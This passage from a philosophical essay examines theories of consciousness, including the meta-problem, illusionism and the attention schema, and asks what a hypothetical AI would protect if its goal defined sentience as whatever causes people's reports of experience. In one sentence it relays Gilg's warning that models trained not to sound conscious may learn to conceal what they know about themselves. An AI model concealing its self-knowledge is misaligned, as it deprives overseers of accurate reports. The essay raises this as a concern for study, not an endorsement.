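"I'm having a red sensation now" is a judgement about an experience, and "Sensations are mysterious" is a judgement about experience in general. They correspond to consciousness reports and problem reports. Chalmers counts as a judgement whatever state disposes a person to speak and act in the appropriate ways, so a zombie makes the same judgements as its human twin. His own zombie twin sits at a computer writing chapter after chapter on the mysteries of consciousness, and pities *his* zombie twin for doing the same without having any. What he calls the paradox of phenomenal judgement arises from four claims:

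1. The physical world is causally closed, meaning that physical events have sufficient physical causes.
2. The physical facts logically guarantee the facts about what people judge and say about consciousness.
3. The physical facts do not logically guarantee that anyone is conscious, since we can coherently conceive of a world of zombies.
4. We know that we are conscious.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that everything people say about consciousness has a physical explanation. According to claim 3, this explanation neither mentions consciousness nor implies that it exists. Consciousness then seems irrelevant to explaining why people say they have it, so it is hard to see how they could know that they do. Chalmers thinks all four claims are probably true and tries to show that we can accept them together despite this problem.

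He expects the explanation to be fairly ordinary, much like the one in the Astral Codex Ten essay about the rose. A robot that could reflect on what it perceives would say that a red tricycle just looks red, and might start to wonder why red looks the way it does. An AI that studied the cook might find such a mechanism in her. It could then predict everything she says about her pain without finding any reason to think that she feels pain.

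It doesn't follow that her pain has no effects. People can explain an action by describing neurons without mentioning memory, but memory is still relevant because the facts about the neurons logically guarantee the facts about memory. If claim 3 is true, consciousness can't be relevant in this way. Chalmers thinks that even a posteriori physicalists face the paradox, since they agree that nobody can deduce experience from physics. But they can still say that pain causes the report, because they think pain is the brain state that causes it. If they are right, the paradox isn't a problem for the causal definition, which depends only on what causes the report. It is a problem if consciousness is non-physical and has no physical effects. Chalmers leaves open whether consciousness is like that, but grants that it is to give his opponents their strongest case.

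### Referring to an experience by having it

If experience has no effects, it seems that we could not talk about it. Chalmers calls this the argument from reference, which we can set out as follows:

1. A word refers to something only if that thing has a suitable causal connection to the speaker.
2. Experiences have no effects, so they have no such connection to anyone.
3. Therefore nobody can refer to experiences.

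People do refer to their experiences, so one of the premises must be false. Physicalists reject the second, and Chalmers rejects the first. He argues that a phrase can refer to something that has never affected the speaker. "The largest star in the universe", for example, refers to a particular star whether or not that star has ever affected anyone on Earth. He says a word needs only a primary intension to refer, which is a rule that determines what the word would pick out for a given speaker in each way the world might turn out to be. For many words the rule involves causes, because we usually talk about things we know about, and the things we know about usually affect us. But he holds that we know experience directly, so the rule for "consciousness" can pick out something with which the speaker is directly acquainted.

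Chalmers bases his argument for acquaintance on our certainty that we are conscious. If a belief is justified only by a causal link to its object, the link could be missing while everything seems the same to the believer. A brain in a vat, for example, could be wrong about chairs. Chalmers argues that nobody could be wrong in this way about being conscious, because how things seem to us consists partly of conscious experience. He concludes that our knowledge of consciousness must rest on something more direct than a causal link, and he says that it rests on having the experience. He allows that people can misjudge their experiences, for example when they are distracted. Critics object that his zombie twin would also claim to be acquainted with experience. He replies that the twin would say the same thing but would lack the evidence.

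This argument will convince only people who already accept that we are certain of being conscious. Chalmers more or less concedes this when he says that anyone who thinks our evidence leaves open whether we are zombies should conclude that we are, since that gives a simpler picture of the world.

Acquaintance also affects what our concepts contain. Suppose ripe tomatoes give one person the colour experience that grass gives another. Each has a concept of "the experience that red things usually cause in me", and these two concepts work the same way. But each also has a concept of the quality itself, and Chalmers thinks these second concepts differ because the experience is part of the concept. A speaker can fully convey such a concept only to listeners who have the relevant experience.

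This suggests that programmers could not fully convey their concept of pain to a machine that feels nothing, though he does not apply it to AI. He imagines a zombie saying "You are conscious" to a conscious person, and then to a being with some hidden property that is neither functional nor felt. He says it is hard to see how the zombie's concept could be specific enough to tell the two cases apart. An AI without experience might have the same difficulty with the word "sentience".

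The programmers might avoid this problem by having the AI borrow the word's reference from people who do have experiences. In *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) suggests a similar reply for physicalists accused of changing the subject. They can say that they are referring to whatever realists refer to when realists attend to their own experiences, and that they disagree only about its nature. An AI's goal could similarly define sentience as whatever humans are acquainted with in introspection. If Chalmers is right about reference, this definition would refer to experience even if experience had no effects.

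The AI would still have to work out what the phrase referred to from brains and behaviour alone. Chalmers has the same difficulty in building a theory of consciousness, and he also relies on reports. He assumes that what people say about their experiences is mostly accurate, though he admits nobody can prove this, and looks for the simplest laws connecting those experiences to physical processes. On this approach, reports are evidence of consciousness but do not define it. An AI that took this approach could conclude from the laws that a creature was sentient, even if the creature had nothing like the human mechanism for making reports.

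### What the AI would be protecting

Whether the causal definition succeeds depends on how consciousness is related to the processes that produce the reports. For Chalmers, these are roughly steps 3 and 4 in the cook's case, a first-order state and an introspective representation of it. The table lists five possible relations, adapted from his list with a common form of functionalism added. The last column applies each one to an AI, which he does not do.

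| Relation | What it would mean | What the AI would protect |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness is identical with part of the process | It is either the first-order state or the introspective representation of it | Consciousness, if the AI chooses the right part |
| The process realises consciousness | Consciousness is a function that the brain carries out | Consciousness, if the AI preserves the function |
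| Consciousness causes the process | A non-physical mind acts on the brain, as Descartes believed | Consciousness, perhaps described only as "whatever acts on the brain here" |
| Consciousness realises the process | Experience does the causal work that a computational description leaves unnamed | Consciousness, if the AI preserves what does the work and not only the pattern |
| Consciousness accompanies the process | Laws of nature connect brain states to experiences that have no effects | A brain process, together with any experience that the laws attach to it |

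Chalmers also considers the view that consciousness does not exist, and the view that nobody can explain people's intuitions about it without mentioning it.

He finds the fourth relation in the table the most promising. We can explain what a person does by describing a computation, without mentioning the neurons that carry it out. He suggests that experience might similarly carry out the process behind the reports, but admits that it is far from clear how.

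This possibility is dangerous for an AI that thinks in terms of computations. If the AI moved the cook onto new hardware that performed the same computation as her brain, Bernice's fear about the robot neurons could come true. In that case, experience would have carried out the computation in the cook's brain, but something else would carry it out in the hardware. The cook would still say that hot pans hurt, but she would no longer feel anything.

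If consciousness merely accompanies the process that causes the reports, the definition might still work fairly well. Chalmers prefers a version on which experience accompanies the first-order state whether or not introspection represents it. On that version, an animal that cannot introspect may still feel pain. An AI would protect that animal if it identified the first-order state as the cause of the reports, but not if it identified the introspective mechanism as the cause.

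Chalmers himself thinks it would be extremely strange if the mechanisms responsible for consciousness played little or no role in producing judgements about it. He therefore challenges anyone who proposes a mechanism as the basis of consciousness to explain how it helps to produce those judgements. Integrated information theory does badly on this test, because a simulation with no integrated information could make all the same reports as any highly integrated system. Global workspace theory does better, since people can plausibly report only information that is widely available in the brain, although this does not explain why they find consciousness puzzling. An AI using the causal definition would apply much the same test. A realist who rejects the definition could still think it a good way to search for the basis of consciousness.

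### Whether the match is luck

If the processes behind the reports could have occurred without consciousness, it looks like luck that people are right when they say they are conscious. Chalmers turns this into an argument for illusionism:

1. There is an explanation of our intuitions about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, and the intuitions are correct, their correctness is a coincidence.
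3. The correctness of the intuitions is not a coincidence.
4. Therefore the intuitions are not correct.

Chalmers's main reply is that "independent" can mean several things. A physicist could explain people's beliefs about tables without mentioning tables, but it is no coincidence that those beliefs are true, because tables cause them. If experience carries out the processes behind the reports, it causes the intuitions too. He admits that this does not remove all the discomfort, because it still seems lucky that experience carries out these processes when something else could have, and that we do not live in a world of zombies or in one where the processes that go with our pain produce pleasure.

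Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, asks what Chalmers means by "lucky", and whether the mere possibility of separation is enough to create a problem. He imagines that experiences are identical with certain carbon-based states of the brain. Creatures with silicon brains might then have evolved to perform the same computations and make the same reports without having experiences in this sense. So the computations and consciousness could have come apart. But on this theory the difference between the two kinds of creature is trivial, and the silicon creatures have true beliefs about their own states. That our computations run on carbon is then unremarkable. (It would also matter little whether an AI's definition of sentience included the silicon creatures.)

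Pautz thinks the real problem is normative harmony, his term for the fit between what our experiences give us reason to do and what we actually do. The problem arises from three assumptions: that experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, that by their nature they give us reasons, and that the physical world is causally closed. Pain gives a cook a reason to pull her hand away from a hot pan, but on these assumptions a brain state, not the pain, moves her hand. Yet the laws that connect brain states to experiences always seem to pair the movement with a feeling that makes it reasonable. To show that these laws could have been different, Pautz describes a world physically identical to ours in which oranges taste like rotten flesh, but people eat them eagerly and say they taste great.

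Saying that the laws could not have been different doesn't solve the problem. If experiences are distinct from brain states but necessarily depend on them, the two could never occur separately, but this would still not explain why they fit so well. Pautz concludes that the possibility of separation is neither sufficient nor necessary for the problem.

In the world where oranges taste of rotten flesh, an AI using the causal definition would observe exactly what it observes in ours. If its goal were to give people good experiences, it would make sure they had plenty of oranges. But a doctor or a friend would make the same mistake, so the mistake does not come from the causal definition.

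Physicalists who identify experiences with brain states avoid the problem, because they don't think there are two separate things that have to fit together. Pautz thinks they must therefore deny that pain is bad by its very nature. They would probably say that a brain state is bad because people want it to stop, which he finds unbelievable. He also rejects the identity theory for other reasons. One is that something with no parts could conceivably have an experience but could not have a pattern of neural activity. He has no good solution of his own.

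### If the science were finished

Suppose that an AI found out exactly how human brains produce problem reports. White argues that this would not tell it which view of consciousness was right. He distinguishes three views:

- Non-reductive realists say that consciousness exists and is not physical. They can explain problem reports by saying that consciousness accompanies or carries out the processes that produce them.
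- Reductive realists say that consciousness is a physical state or a function that physical states realise. They can say that this state helps to produce the reports, and that introspection misleads people about its nature.
- Eliminativists say that consciousness does not exist. They can say that introspection represents the brain as having properties that it lacks.

White thinks we could not decide which explanation of the reports is correct without already having chosen a view, since each view comes with its own explanation. The difficulty is worse for extraterrestrials or future AI systems that are physically very different from us. A non-reductive realist could consistently hold that experience helps to produce our problem reports and that unconscious processes produce theirs.

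White uses the same point to defend realists against the charge that they are right only by luck. If a rival theory can also explain the reports, the choice between the theories remains open, but realism has not been shown to be false. He adds that the reports are not our only evidence, because we can also reflect on our own experiences. An AI could not do this for us. It could study only our reports and our brains, so it would have less evidence than we do.

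White sets a high standard, however, counting progress on the meta-problem as shedding significant light on consciousness only if it rules out at least one of the three views. He accepts that it might rule out particular physical theories, which could help an AI choose between, say, global workspace theory and integrated information theory. But the AI could not learn this way whether the mechanism it had found was the experience itself or only accompanied it.

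### What guided the programmers

Physicalists can reply that if consciousness has no effect on what people say, it has no effect on what they type either. A programmer might want the goal she writes for an AI to protect consciousness itself, and not merely whatever causes people to report it. If her experiences have no effects, brain processes account for every word she types. Her zombie twin would write the same goal and object just as strongly that the causal definition misses what matters.

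This applies Yudkowsky's complaint about a lucky match between experience and speech to writing a goal. Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's charge that, on such a theory, Chalmers's own papers are right only through "a separate and additional miracle".

Chalmers answers that a person is more than a brain. The programmer is acquainted with her experiences, and this can justify her beliefs and let her words refer to consciousness, whatever causes her to type them. But the AI receives only the words, and her experiences had no influence on which words she chose. She could not have improved the goal by paying closer attention to her experiences, because they would not have affected what she wrote next.

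The charge doesn't apply to people who think consciousness acts on the brain or carries out its processes. But on their view consciousness is among the causes of the reports, so the causal definition might identify it. Only those who think consciousness merely accompanies the reports have to accept the charge, and it doesn't prove them wrong. An AI might protect the cause of the reports and still lose the experience, in which case people would go on saying they were conscious.

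## The view that the reports come from an introspective error

Illusionists hold that people have never had phenomenal consciousness, so an AI that protected the cause of their reports could not make them lose it. On this view, it seems to exist only because introspection misrepresents brain states. Illusionists agree that the cook has burned her fingers, that her brain has registered the damage and that she wants it to stop. They deny only that these states have the felt quality she seems to find in them when she introspects.

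### What illusionists deny

In *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, Frankish (2016) compares the problem of consciousness with psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If somebody seemed to have this power, scientists could revise physics to make room for it, explain it by a known force such as electromagnetism, or look for the trick. Dualists take the first approach to consciousness, most physicalists take the second, and illusionists take the third.

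Frankish uses "experience" for the states that our sensory systems produce, and he has no doubt that these exist. They carry information, such as where an injury is and how bad, and they affect what we think, want and do. Introspection bundles all this together and presents it as a single, simple feel, without representing all the detail. Frankish borrows Georges Rey's comparison to a child in a dark cinema who takes the cartoon creatures to be real because her eyes do not register the separate frames.

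Many physicalists hold a milder view, which Frankish calls weak illusionism. They think that the feel of pain is real and physical, and that introspection is wrong only in presenting it as private, indescribable and independent of everything else. This is roughly Papineau's position. Strong illusionism, which Frankish defends, also denies that the feel is real. He replaces it with what he calls a quasi-phenomenal property, which is a physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as phenomenal. Quasi-phenomenal redness, for example, is whatever physical property typically triggers introspective representations of phenomenal redness. It has no feel, and it may turn out to be a complicated jumble of brain properties.

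This has nearly the same form as the causal definition, because both identify a property by the representations or judgements it produces in people. Frankish uses it to challenge weak illusionists. If they think feels are real, they must say what a feel is beyond the property that makes people believe in one. He doubts anyone can do this and still explain feels physically.

He also gives an argument for illusionism that does not assume that consciousness would have to be non-physical:

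1. If something resists physical explanation and we can detect it from only one perspective, the simplest explanation is that it is an illusion.
2. Phenomenal properties resist physical explanation, and we can detect them only by introspection.
3. We could be wrong about them, because a mind has to represent a property in order to think about it or report it, and representations can be false.
4. Therefore phenomenal properties are probably illusory.

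Chalmers would reject the third line, since he holds that we know our experiences by direct acquaintance. Frankish replies that acquaintance would be of little use to us, because the systems that produce our thoughts, memories and speech work with representations and could not use the certainty that acquaintance gives.

A more common objection is that if someone seems to be in pain, then she is in pain. Frankish answers that this is trivially true if "seems" means having a state that feels like pain. He uses the word to mean that she represents herself as having a painful feel, which she could do without having one. Most people will find it hard to believe that a mere representation could seem so vivid. Frankish agrees that illusionists need to explain this. He calls this the illusion problem and does not claim to have solved it.

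### The attention schema

A solution would have to describe a mechanism that produces the mistake. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano has proposed one, the attention schema theory, which he presents in *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (2019) as an answer to Chalmers's meta-problem. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, explain it with the example of a person looking at an apple:

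1. Attention. Signals from the apple compete in the brain with signals from everything else in view. The apple's signals win, grow stronger and have more influence on memory, decisions and speech.
2. Models of the apple and the self. The brain constructs a simplified description of the apple and another of the person. These let her say that the apple is red or that her arm is raised, but not that she is aware of anything.
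3. A model of attention. The brain also describes the relation between the two, which is that she is attending to the apple. This description is the attention schema. It covers what attention does but leaves out the neurons and the competing signals, because the brain has no use for those details.
4. Judgement. Relying on this model, she concludes that she has something inside her, with no definite place or physical parts, that takes hold of the apple and lets her act on it.
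5. Report. She says that she is aware of the apple.

The brain would construct such a model for the same reason it models the body. People control an arm better when their brains keep track of where it is, and if the arm is numb and out of sight they have trouble even holding it still. Graziano and Webb think that a model of attention helps the brain control attention. They predict that people can attend to something without being aware of it, but will control their attention less well when they are unaware of it, and they cite some studies that support this. Wilterson and Graziano later built an artificial agent that had to direct its visual attention, and found that it did so better with an attention schema than without. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) points out that this result supports the claim about control but does not test the claim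 about subjective experience.

In the cook's case, attention would strengthen the first-order state that registers the burn, and the attention schema would supply the introspective representation. But it is hard to see how a model of attention could explain why the burn hurts, since she can attend just as closely to a pleasant taste. In *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, Thorat and Chopra (2026) treat Graziano's theory as a useful example of how to connect a function of awareness to people's reports about it. They observe that the theory is most fully worked out for the control of attention, and that a complete theory would also have to explain how pain hurts and why red looks more like orange than like blue. The missing explanation of pain is a serious omission for anyone who uses "sentience" narrowly, to mean the capacity for good or bad feelings.

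In *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), Graziano compares a person's description of her own consciousness to an over-photocopied picture of a house, which is misleading but still depicts a real house. In his theory, the real process that introspection misrepresents is attention. He therefore prefers the word "caricature" to "illusion", although Susan Blackmore, a psychologist who shares his general outlook, quotes him as admitting that the theory is "a kind of illusionism" and that saying so "is the kiss of death for a theory". He reserves the name "hard illusionism" for the view that the brain's model of consciousness represents nothing at all. He thinks this unlikely, because evolution would probably not have made nearly every human brain spend energy on modelling something that doesn't exist. Frankish's strong illusionism is not hard illusionism in this sense, because it holds that quasi-phenomenal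 properties are real.

Graziano also proposes three tests for identifying what the brain's model of consciousness represents. He bases them on the case of a man who closes his eyes and describes his arm. The thing modelled must be able to affect neurons, resemble the description in outline, and change when the description changes. The match need not be perfect, because a person can still feel an arm after losing it. Graziano argues that attention passes all three tests. For example, a driver who says he was not conscious of a road sign was almost certainly not attending to it.

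An AI could use the same tests to apply the causal definition, although Graziano did not design them for that purpose. They would exclude the burn, since an anaesthetic can change what the cook says without changing the burn. They would not settle whether the AI should protect the model or the thing it models.

### If the definition picks out nothing

Suppose illusionism is true and an AI traces the reports to their source. It finds a brain state, a mechanism that misrepresents that state, and no phenomenal consciousness. "Sentience" could then refer to nothing, to the misrepresented state, or to the mechanism, and illusionists have said things that favour each answer. Applying what they said to an AI's goal is a further step that they did not take.

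Taken literally, the causal definition must refer to something, because the reports have a cause. It could fail to refer only if it also required the cause to be roughly what people say it is. Those who use the definition might well want to add this requirement, to avoid ending up like the believers whose AI served a tendency of the human brain instead of God. With the requirement added, the term would refer to nothing if illusionism is true. Tartaglia, in *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, argues that if ordinary physicalism is true, nothing in the world fits our phenomenal concept of consciousness, even if we can use that concept to think about brain states.

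Frankish suggests that this could happen if our concept of the feel of red combines an ability to recognise a certain brain state with a theory that the state has a simple, private and immediately known quality. We would recognise the state correctly, but the combined concept would refer to nothing because the theory is false. He compares the concept to the phrase "that kind of ectoplasm" as used by a credulous spectator at a séance.

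Frankish thinks that in everyday life we would go on talking about feels as we talk about fiction. When Lucy says after a performance of *King Lear* that Lear's anguish was heartbreaking, she means the fictional anguish, not the actor's words and gestures that caused the illusion of it. In the same way, he says, what interests us about our own experience is "the illusion itself, not the mechanisms that cause it". This counts against the causal definition, because it suggests that a definition in terms of causes would miss what people care about even if illusionism is true.

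Frankish also admits that illusionism is hard to reconcile with theories on which causal connections alone fix what a concept represents. If they did, "phenomenal redness" would refer to quasi-phenomenal redness, and illusionists would be wrong to say that nothing has phenomenal redness. He prefers to explain the meaning of such concepts by their role in our thinking. So an illusionist can hardly accept a purely causal theory of reference for our ordinary words about experience, but could still write a causal definition for an AI, because a programmer can stipulate what a new term refers to.

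If the term did turn out to be empty, the AI would have no sentience to protect. This part of its goal would give it no reason to care whether the cook was comfortable or in agony, and how it treated her would depend on its other goals. The builders would need to have told it in advance to stop and consult them if it found that one of its central terms referred to nothing.

### If it picks out the state that introspection misrepresents

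The philosopher Derk Pereboom compares introspection to vision, which arguably represents objects as having colours that resemble our sensations. Objects have no such colours, but according to Frankish, scientists redefined colours as the properties that cause our colour sensations rather than conclude that nothing is coloured. He says that we could likewise keep the term "phenomenal properties" by redefining it to mean the properties that cause our representations of feels, which are the quasi-phenomenal ones. This is very close to the causal definition. Frankish worries that the redefinition would cause confusion and thinks scientists might do better to drop the term, but he is willing to say that consciousness exists if the word covers states with quasi-phenomenal properties. *Are Feels Real?*, a critical essay on two papers that he published in 2022, notes that he says feels are real,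 and objects that illusionism does not allow for them.

An AI that accepted this redefinition would protect the states that people introspect, such as the one that registers the cook's burn. Frankish leaves open which properties of those states introspection responds to. Introspection might respond only to the information the states carry, or also to how neurons encode it, or to the reactions and associations the states set off. If the cook's urge to pull away is part of what makes her state seem painful, then an AI that removed the urge but left the signal would have changed the state it was supposed to protect.

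Pereboom also describes two ways to carry out the redefinition, which would give the AI different goals. The first identifies the feel of pain with the neural property that normally causes people to represent such a feel, so a machine without neurons could never have it. The second identifies the feel with the property of being a neural state that could cause such a representation. Many different brain states could have that property, and if we drop Pereboom's requirement that the state be neural, a machine's state could have it too.

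On Graziano's theory, the misrepresented process is attention, or perhaps something broader. He suggests that attention, the global workspace and integrated information are partial descriptions of one thing, the brain's deep and selective processing of information. If so, an AI might not have to choose between those theories to find what it should protect. But it would probably protect too much, because Graziano thinks that selective processing has nothing to do with consciousness unless the system also models it. Many animals may attend to things without modeling their attention, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that the neural networks behind current language models arguably have an attention mechanism already.

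Human cases raise the same difficulty. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they can often guess correctly what is there. Graziano cites experiments indicating that they can also attend to things there. If sentience were attention, these patients would be visually sentient of things they sincerely say they cannot see. An AI that started from their reports would have a reason to look further along the chain of causes.

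### If it picks out the mechanism

The next candidate in the causal chain is the mechanism that misrepresents the state. Graziano and Webb write that subjective awareness is the brain's internal model of attention, which seems to identify consciousness with the model. In the later article, Graziano says that asking which part of the system contains the consciousness makes no more sense than asking which part of a car contains its "drive-around essence". An AI with the causal definition would still need an answer, because its goal would require it to protect something in particular.

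Frankish comes close to equating our inner life with the mechanism that causes the reports when he discusses zombies. Since illusionists say that we lack phenomenal consciousness, they must grant that we are zombies in the technical sense. But Frankish says we still have an inner life, which consists in a form of introspective self-awareness that creates the illusion of rich experience.

The clearest statement of this option is Gilg's *Building Conscious\* AI* (2025), which uses the term consciousness\* for whatever process in the mind makes people regularly mistake some of their states for phenomenal ones. Gilg credits Frankish's notion of a quasi-phenomenal property as the inspiration, though that notion refers to what introspection misrepresents, not to the process that misrepresents it. On Graziano's theory, consciousness\* would be the attention schema. Gilg thinks researchers should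 ask whether an AI has the architecture that produces reports and intuitions about consciousness, rather than whether it is phenomenally conscious, because they can investigate the first question scientifically.

An AI that protected consciousness\* would protect beings capable of making this introspective error. That would include a machine with the right model of its own attention and exclude an animal that could be injured but could not represent its own states. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, such a machine might say that it felt as if it had a mind focused on your words, and on Graziano's theory it would not be lying, because it would be reporting what its model contained, as humans do.

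The definition would also have some odd consequences for people. Frankish says that learning about illusionism does not dispel the illusion, but that meditation might partly do so. A meditator who dispelled it completely would no longer have a working mechanism of this kind, so the AI would conclude that she was no longer sentient, even though she would presumably say that she could still burn her fingers and mind it. The AI might then have a reason to discourage meditation.

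Drawing on the philosopher François Kammerer, Gilg argues that consciousness\* matters less morally than people suppose, and that developers should seriously consider building it into AI systems. A system that could model attention might better understand what people are attending to and report more accurately on its own states. Gilg also warns that if companies train their models not to sound conscious, the models may learn to conceal what they know about themselves. Gilg values the mechanism mainly for what it does and does not propose that an AI should protect it, whereas the causal definition would make it the object of moral concern.

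In a post, Gilg compared consciousness to white light, which people regarded as pure and basic until Newton showed that it is a mixture of colours. A commenter objected that explaining something does not eliminate it. Newton showed what white light is made of, not that it doesn't exist, and the commenter argued that explaining consciousness in the same way would solve the hard problem rather than dismiss it. Gilg conceded that the analogy was weaker than it had seemed and offered another version, while admitting to moving the goalposts a little. In this version, white light is real but "whiteness as pure luminance" is not, and illusionists similarly eliminate phenomenal consciousness while explaining our intuitions about it.

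That reply describes the illusionist position without giving a reason to hold it. Gilg's answer to another comment, about heat, is more helpful. People a thousand years ago had some false beliefs about heat, but a real process matched their concept well enough for the word to survive. Gilg thinks our concept of consciousness includes too many strange properties for a real process to match it that well, but allows that there may be no sharp line and that consciousness could be a borderline case.

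The causal definition takes its form from Kripke's account of heat, so this disagreement bears on it. A physicalist and an illusionist could agree on every detail of the mechanism that makes the cook say she is in pain and still disagree about whether to call it an error. They differ over how many of people's beliefs about experience must be true for the word to still refer to something. The definition does not require the AI to settle this, and an AI that had identified the mechanism as sentience would protect it either way.

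### A program that cannot name its colours

Muehlhauser and the programmer Buck Shlegeris built a small program that shows what a very simple version of such a mechanism might look like. In *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*, Muehlhauser (2017) explains that they wanted to see whether some processes proposed by Chalmers, Kammerer and others would produce people's judgements about experience. He also wanted to test the suspicion that a fairly simple program could satisfy many theories of consciousness.

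A user can tell the program that it has "experienced" a colour, or ask it a question. Each colour is a number from 0 to 255, arranged in a circle so that 255 is next to 0. The program stores the numbers in memory in the order it received them. It answers questions using a theorem prover, which is software that works out what follows from a set of axioms. The theorem prover receives only the sizes of the differences between the stored numbers. It has no access to the numbers themselves, and no information about why it lacks the rest.

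The program can therefore report whether its first colour was the same as its sixth, or more like its second than its third. If the user asks whether its fourth colour was number 20, it answers that it doesn't know. It judges that each colour has a definite value of its own, but it cannot report what the value is. Muehlhauser compares this to Chalmers's suggestion that colours seem indescribable because the brain loses information in processing them and cannot detect the loss.

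The program also judges that an inverted spectrum is possible, meaning that another agent might have systematically different colour experiences and nobody could tell. The reason is easy to see with some invented numbers for three agents looking at the same three objects:

| Agent | Stored colours | Difference between 1st and 2nd | Between 1st and 3rd | Between 2nd and 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
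| A | 20, 21, 120 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| B, with every colour moved on by 100 | 120, 121, 220 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| C, with the order of colours reversed | 236, 235, 136 | 1 | 100 | 99 |

The differences are identical for both agents, so a theorem prover that receives only the differences cannot distinguish the agents. When the program is asked whether two agents must have the same experience of a given hue, it outputs that the experiences could be the same or different.

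The program's other judgement is that an agent can be mistaken about the world but not about its own experiences. This follows from a simple theory of mind that Shlegeris gave the program. Kammerer had proposed the theory to explain why people find illusionism so hard to believe. On this theory, someone has a misleading experience of something when the thing is absent but they are affected just as they would be by an accurate experience of it. For example, to have a misleading experience of their own pain, they would have to be affected just as they would be by an accurate one. That would require them to be in pain, so the pain would have to be both present and absent, which is impossible.

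Muehlhauser did not claim that the program was conscious, and he said that by his own moral intuitions it was not "close" to mattering morally. He also did not claim to have reproduced the illusion. He said the program would have illustrated illusionism better if it had clearly been wrong to judge that agents cannot be mistaken about their experiences, but he and Shlegeris had decided against the extra work.

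On a strict reading of Gilg's definition, the program does not count as having consciousness\*, because it does not misrepresent its states as having a special felt quality. It lacks information about those states, but it correctly judges that its colours have definite values that it cannot state, since the numbers are in its memory.

The causal definition instead depends on whether the program can be in a state of the same kind as the one that causes human reports. The program partly passes Byrnes's test of whether a machine says what humans say for similar reasons. It derived the idea of an inverted spectrum from a belief about how colours are related, without access to the colours themselves, rather than copying it from human writing, and people may do something similar. But its judgements resemble problem reports more than consciousness reports, and nothing in it corresponds to the cook's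 "I am in pain". It has no injury to register, nothing it wants to stop and no attention to model. The program would be sentient only if an AI read "the same kind" very loosely, to mean just that a system stores some information and cannot fully describe it. The AI would then have to prevent people from deleting the program.

Muehlhauser had hoped to go further and build a series of programs, each with more of the features of human consciousness, until researchers found it hard to name one that was missing. He and Shlegeris stopped because the programming took more effort and taught them less than they had expected, and because Muehlhauser thought few people would read an explanation of even ten such mechanisms. Others could still build the series. If the mechanism in humans is sentience, some later program in the series would be sentient too, but the phrase "the same kind" doesn't determine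 which program would be the first.

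## The view that nothing settles what the definition refers to

There may be no answer to how much a machine must have in common with a human brain to be "of the same kind". In *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, Papineau argues that no amount of research will identify exactly one material property as pain, because the word "pain" isn't precise enough to refer to just one. He accepts that pain is real and material. In a later paper with Christopher Devlin Brown, he argues that nothing settles whether a purely physical state could count as conscious at all. Both arguments bear on the causal definition, though neither was about the goals of an AI.

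### Too many properties fit the reports

An AI with the causal definition would work much as Papineau thinks scientists must. Scientists start from what people say about their experiences, as chemists started from samples of water. They can then look for a material property that is present whenever people say they are in pain and absent whenever they deny it. Vervet monkeys can't report their experiences, so experiments on their brains don't directly show what they feel, if they feel anything.

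This rules out a lot. If certain neurons are active only during stabbing pains, their activity isn't necessary for pain, since people report other pains without it. If some activity occurs during both pain and sensations of heat, it isn't sufficient for pain. The results can be surprising. For example, people report no experience of some of the visual processing that guides their hands, and patients who take morphine for pain may say they still feel it but no longer mind.

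Suppose the search ends with P, a strictly physical property of human brains that is present exactly when people report pain. The parts of a brain with P affect one another in a certain pattern. Let S be the property of having that pattern, whatever the parts are made of. Every human with P also has S, so S fits the reports equally well. Many properties like S exist, because one can describe the pattern at the level of physiology, neurons or computation.

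Other candidates differ in whether they include anything outside the body. Some philosophers identify experiences with representations, and most materialists think that what a brain state represents depends partly on its causes or history. To represent an elephant, for example, a brain needs a suitable connection to elephants. A "broad" property includes such connections, while a "narrow" one includes only what is inside the skin. In ordinary humans, the two occur together. Papineau adds that, for consciousness in general, some candidates involve thoughts about one's own mental states and others involve only attention.

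### Asking the silicon double

The obvious remedy is to find a creature that has one property without the other. It would have to be S without P, which is possible, since P guarantees the pattern and so can't occur without S. Papineau imagines a silicon double with the same detailed structure as a human being but a different chemistry. If you prick it with a pin, it will have S but not P, and you can ask it whether that hurts.

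Asking the double whether it is in pain can't tell us whether pain is S or P. The double will answer "I am in pain" either way, because anything with our structure will behave as we do. If pain is S, the double is in pain and is saying so. If pain is P, it isn't in pain, and its words mean something else. We therefore can't interpret its answer without already knowing whether pain is S or P.

Papineau replies that we can still trust other humans, because our reason for trusting them doesn't depend on what they say. Conscious properties depend on physical ones, and other people's brains are physically like ours, so they presumably have experiences like ours. This reason applies only where the physical likeness holds. If surgeons had replaced a patient's pain mechanisms with silicon, we would have no more reason to trust the patient's reports of pain than the double's. Similarly, if men and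 women turned out to have different neural arrangements for pain that performed the same computation, women could take other women's reports of pain at face value, but not men's.

The same difficulty affects the choice between broad and narrow properties. Suppose a being were exactly like you inside but had formed by chance in a swamp. It would have no history of contact with the world, yet it would describe its experiences in the same words you use.

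The causal definition refers to the cause of the reports, not merely to something that accompanies them, and this requirement could be used to argue for either P or S. The argument for P is that only strictly physical events have real causal power. Papineau isn't convinced, because structural properties depend on physical ones and are not obviously weaker as causes. The argument for S, which Papineau does not make, is that the double still makes the same reports without P. Someone who thinks pain is P will answer that the silicon removed the pain and left its usual effects. The argument for S also proves too much. If an AI may ignore whatever the reports can do without, it can keep simplifying the structure until only a device for producing the sentences remains, and then it might as well have used a behavioural definition.

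### Whale oil

Papineau goes further and thinks there is no fact about whether the double is in pain, not even one we can never discover. He explains this with an example from Block's *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002). Speakers of an Arctic language had a word for whale oil, and then a petroleum product arrived that looked the same and had the same uses. The word applied to the new product if it meant anything with that appearance and use, but not if it meant a substance of a certain chemical or biological type. Nobody had needed to choose between these meanings, so the earlier use of the word doesn't settle whether it applied.

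Papineau says that "pain" is like the word for whale oil, in that it is uncertain what sort of property it refers to, so "not even God" could tell whether the double is in pain. "Bald" is vague in a different way, because there is no definite number of hairs at which baldness begins.

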